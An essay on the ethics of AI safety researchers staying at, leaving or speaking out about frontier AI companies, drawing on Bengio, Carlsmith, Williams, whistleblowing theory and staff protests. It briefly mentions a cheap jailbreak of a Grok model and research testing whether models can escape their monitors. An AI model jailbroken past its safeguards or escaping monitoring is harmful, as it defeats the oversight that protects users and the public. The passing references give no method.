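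Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who quits an AI company is still affected by its next model, so she has a reason to stay and limit the damage. But the worse the organisation behaves, the more its worried members feel needed, so they can use this reason to stay indefinitely. People who just want to keep their jobs can use it too.

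His example was the Johnson administration, where some officials privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them object, came to expect the objections, and continued the war. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had heard both sides. A safety team could easily end up in this role. The best evidence that it hasn't would be a costly decision in the team's favor, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

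### Bengio's case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio made the best-known appeal for researchers to leave in an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to those he had trained or who had learned from his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because those efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time, and he rejected each company's claim that it has to win because only it will use the technology morally.

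This argument can be taken further than Bengio takes it. Safety work that doesn't conflict with shipping a model often helps the company ship it. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons may allow a company to sell a model that it would otherwise hold back under its safety framework, and an agent that stays within its instructions is a better product. A researcher who does her job well may therefore bring the next, more dangerous model closer. But this assumes that the company would have waited for the safeguard. Some companies evidently don't wait for strong safeguards, as FAR.AI's cheap jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5 showed.

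Bengio's other main argument is about motivated reasoning, and he uses himself as the example. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. He sees something similar in Coxon's description of Anthropic, where people accept that the race is happening and focus on making their own work as safe as possible.

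This is a good reason for a researcher to distrust her own arguments for staying, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong. People who have left also have a motive to believe that leaving was necessary. Bengio has an interest too, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it lacked time "and people like you".

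He also conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", particularly that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. A researcher who leaves for LawZero loses access to the most capable models, and many of the behaviours that worry her may appear only in those.

### The case for staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case for working inside an AI company in unusual detail when he left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He joined even though he thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. He also writes that a wiser world would not yet allow any company to build superintelligence.

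Carlsmith joined anyway, because he thinks frontier companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most capable models and publishing the results, demonstrating frightening behaviour, and setting an example of careful testing. Some of this would also help people who want to slow AI down, because a company's evidence that its own product is dangerous is hard to dismiss. Carlsmith supports slowing down too, but he points out that a pause would mainly provide time for research on making AI safe, which somebody has to do.

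Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his argument doesn't depend on that view. By default, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful institution therefore needs a specific reason to think that her work pushes the other way. A researcher who tests whether models can escape their monitors has such a reason, at least if executives act on the results. A researcher who makes training faster will find it much harder to identify one.

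Carlsmith also lists drawbacks. His presence could make the public trust Anthropic too much, and the company already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI risk. He could also lose the freedom to say what he thinks. Before joining, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there. He wrote that if he could no longer do the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

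In the discussion under his essay, one reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares. An Anthropic employee replied that a person's social and professional surroundings distort her views far more than her shares do. If so, a researcher could give away all her shares and still reason badly because the colleagues she spends time with are all staying. She might do better to decide in advance what would make her leave, and to tell someone outside the company what she decided.

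Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument for the whole company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his reply in October to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei said Anthropic was trying to start a "race to the top" by showing that it is possible to build the technology responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He cited costly choices such as strict biological safeguards and support for California's SB 53. Calvin's criticisms had included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the abandoned promise to pause. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and that the safety policy had needed flexibility, though he accepted that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly.

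In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who tries has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". The same reasoning seems to apply to an employee. If she stays because of what she can accomplish inside the company, she has to try to accomplish it, which will often mean disagreeing with her managers.

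### "If I go, someone worse replaces me"

Much of the case for staying depends on who would do the job otherwise. Suppose a researcher lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points, and her replacement would lower it by 0.007. Her presence also adds 0.002 points of risk that the replacement's would not, because she helps the company move faster or because her reputation makes regulators trust it more. By staying, she lowers the risk by a further

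(0.010 − 0.002) − 0.007 = 0.001 points.

If the replacement would achieve 0.009 instead, the answer is −0.001, and she does more good by leaving.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a difference of 0.001 percentage points amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. But nobody can estimate these quantities anywhere near precisely enough to know whether the answer is positive or negative. A researcher can honestly guess 0.007 for her replacement if she wants to stay, or 0.009 if she wants to leave. Bengio's warning about motivated reasoning matters most here, because even a small bias could decide the answer.

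The calculation also leaves out what she would do after leaving and what her replacement would otherwise be doing. If she could lower the risk by 0.002 points at an outside evaluator, leaving would be better by 0.001 points, even with the weaker replacement. If he gave up a job in which he was lowering the risk by 0.001 points, the two options would be equal again.

The calculation also assumes that only one person leaves. A company can probably find one good replacement, but not 100 at once, so the calculation is little help in judging an appeal like Bengio's, which he addressed to many people. A mass departure could do a lot of good if the company slowed down because of it, or a lot of harm if the company carried on with much weaker safeguards. The outcome would depend on how executives responded, and a researcher who has worked with them may be able to predict that better than she can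 estimate exactly how useful she is.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that such calculations settle the matter, even when they are correct. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist who has small children to support and is struggling to find work. An older colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. The colleague points out that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it more enthusiastically.

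If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that it was also a mistake to find it obvious. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. Telling him to set it aside whenever that would lead to better consequences treats him as a channel for producing good results, not as someone who acts from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

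Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting one, and Williams thought that Jim probably should. So a researcher can't ignore consequences just because the work makes her uncomfortable. But "someone worse would do it" isn't enough to justify doing something she believes is deeply wrong.

George's case fits some AI researchers much better than others. A pretraining researcher who thinks companies should not build superintelligence is roughly in George's position, because she would be making the thing she opposes. A safeguards researcher is more like a chemist who develops antidotes in the same laboratory. She can believe in her own work and still object to what her colleagues do with it, but she must decide how much responsibility she has for the rest of the laboratory.

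### When does staying make her complicit?

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin analysed responsibility for other people's wrongdoing. A person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that it does. She does not have to want the wrong to happen. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she acted, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

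Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity counts against an action, but that good results can outweigh it. One of their cases is the refugee camps that formed in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid workers were keeping refugees alive, but people who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other aid groups stayed. On their account, those who stayed could be complicit and still have made the right choice.

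A safeguards researcher is complicit only if her company is doing something wrong, and the main disagreement is over whether it is. If Amodei is right that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, the company may be doing nothing wrong. But if it is wrong to impose a 10% risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it, she contributes to that wrong whenever her work helps the company train or release the next model. Her contribution is probably smaller than a pretraining researcher's, and she doesn't share the aim of winning the race.

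If blame for complicity depends partly on what a person knows, a researcher who is convinced of the danger is more to blame for helping than a colleague who has good reason to think the risk is tiny. Complicity therefore gives the most worried researchers the strongest reason to leave, although theirs are also the voices the company most needs.

Resigning doesn't completely end a researcher's involvement. If she built a classifier that the company relies on to justify its launches, the company will keep using it after she leaves.

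### When must she go public?

Besides staying or leaving, a researcher has to decide whether to tell the public what she knows. The philosopher Richard De George developed an influential set of conditions while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He thought that an employee may go public if

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public
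2. she has told her immediate superior about her concern
3. her superior has done nothing effective and she has exhausted the internal procedures, if necessary up to the board.

She has a duty to go public only if, in addition,

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer
5. she has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to her.

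A researcher may fear a catastrophe within a few years but have no document that proves wrongdoing. Her evidence is the speed of recent progress, the weakness of current methods and what her colleagues tell her. De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do, while this researcher can point only to a risk. But a 10% chance of killing everyone is far worse than the certainty of some fatal car fires, so she seems to meet his first condition if her estimate is sound. Once she has raised the matter internally without success, she may speak publicly. She has no duty to, because she has no document and probably little reason to expect that another warning will change the company's plans.

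These conditions protect the public from poorly supported accusations, but they work less well for AI. The company holds nearly all of the documents, and an employee who takes one may be breaking the law or her contract. Under these conditions, employees would have fewer duties to the public if their company guarded its records closely. Working through every internal procedure could also take until after the next launch.

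Michael Davis objected to De George's approach more generally in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), arguing that it doesn't fit many of the people we admire as whistleblowers. Some of them exposed wrongs that threatened nobody with serious physical harm. Others spoke too late to prevent the harm, like Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger and testified about it after the shuttle broke apart. De George's approach also requires an employee to make large sacrifices to prevent harm by others, which is more than morality usually requires of a bystander.

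Davis thought that an employee has a duty to speak because she is involved in the wrong, not because she could prevent harm. She must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily, and if she believes that this otherwise legitimate organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks publicly. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She doesn't need documentary evidence or any prospect of success.

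On this view, even the researcher without a secret document may have a duty. That depends on whether racing to build superintelligence is a serious wrong and whether her own work contributes to it. She can have good reasons to believe both, since executives have described much of the danger themselves. But she can't be sure that both are true, so she may not know whether she has the duty. She has to act on the best-justified view she can form.

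A researcher who fears the harm would have little to reveal except what she and her colleagues believe and how far the research has got. Evan Hubinger revealed just that when he publicly backed part of Coxon's warning, without resigning or publishing a confidential document. This kind of public honesty seems the least one can expect from someone who stays while believing the work might kill everyone. She should also make clear that she is describing a fear. If she lets readers think she has discovered a cover-up, she misleads them and makes it harder for the next person who really has found one.

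### Can staff change a company together?

A company can easily ignore or replace one employee, so speaking up as a group might let employees stay without giving in. Three well-known cases suggest that this can work, but in each case another factor also contributed to the result.

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

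The protest very probably caused much of this, since Google had previously shown no sign of wanting to leave. But Google also faced bad press and a critical letter from academics, and the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though leaked emails showed that the company hoped for much more. The employees didn't get everything they asked for, as Google finished the contract and continued other military work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons. A year later, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, it was reportedly negotiating for the kind of military arrangement that Anthropic had refused, and its staff were signing letters again.

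The OpenAI letter of November 2023 had far more support. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had said it had jobs for them. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

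The 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned is the clearest example of Hirschman's point that the threat of exit strengthens voice. Nobody could have replaced nearly the whole staff, and they had somewhere else to go. But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's survival. The letter also brought back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted to be candid with it, rather than demanding more safety, and it showed future directors what might happen if they tried to overrule a chief executive. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether staff could force a company to accept a costly pause that its investors opposed.

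The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 28 July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories therefore withheld their names, even though Amodei had signed the petition.

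Support for the open letter varied a lot between companies. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, according to a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The count took workforce sizes from LinkedIn. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, but xAI was conspicuously missing.

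Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees and executives were therefore asking a government to solve a problem that neither felt able to solve alone, and the petition was not mainly a way for staff to pressure their managers.

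The moderate wording helped the petition attract senior people but weakened its request. Soares complained that it was "softpedaling", arguing that engineers would close a bridge even if they disagreed over whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Staff could say this publicly and keep their jobs, which is a real gain for those who stay and speak up.

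The petition's effect on what the companies did is harder to show. Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to growing concern among staff. But the day after the petition appeared, Mowshowitz noted that Altman had already described a partial halt at OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes OpenAI's pause to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is the better explanation, and it probably also led some people to sign.

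The political results have been mixed. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). The petition had asked governments to help with this. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is close to the opposite of what the petition's signatories wanted.

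Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that Coxon's resignation drew a surge of public attention between the petition and the accord, and that company leaders' calls for a slowdown then increased it. But his warning carried weight partly because of Hubinger and Marks, who had stayed at Anthropic. If everyone who agreed with him had already left, reporters could not have found anyone inside the company who shared his concerns.

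OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, but the petition's signatories did not threaten to leave if the government ignored them. A conditional pledge would be stronger. Each researcher would promise to stop work on more capable models if the company crossed an agreed line and, for example, 500 others had made the same promise. A company could not easily replace 500 experienced researchers at once. But the researchers would have to agree on the line in advance, and they would risk far more than people do by signing a petition.
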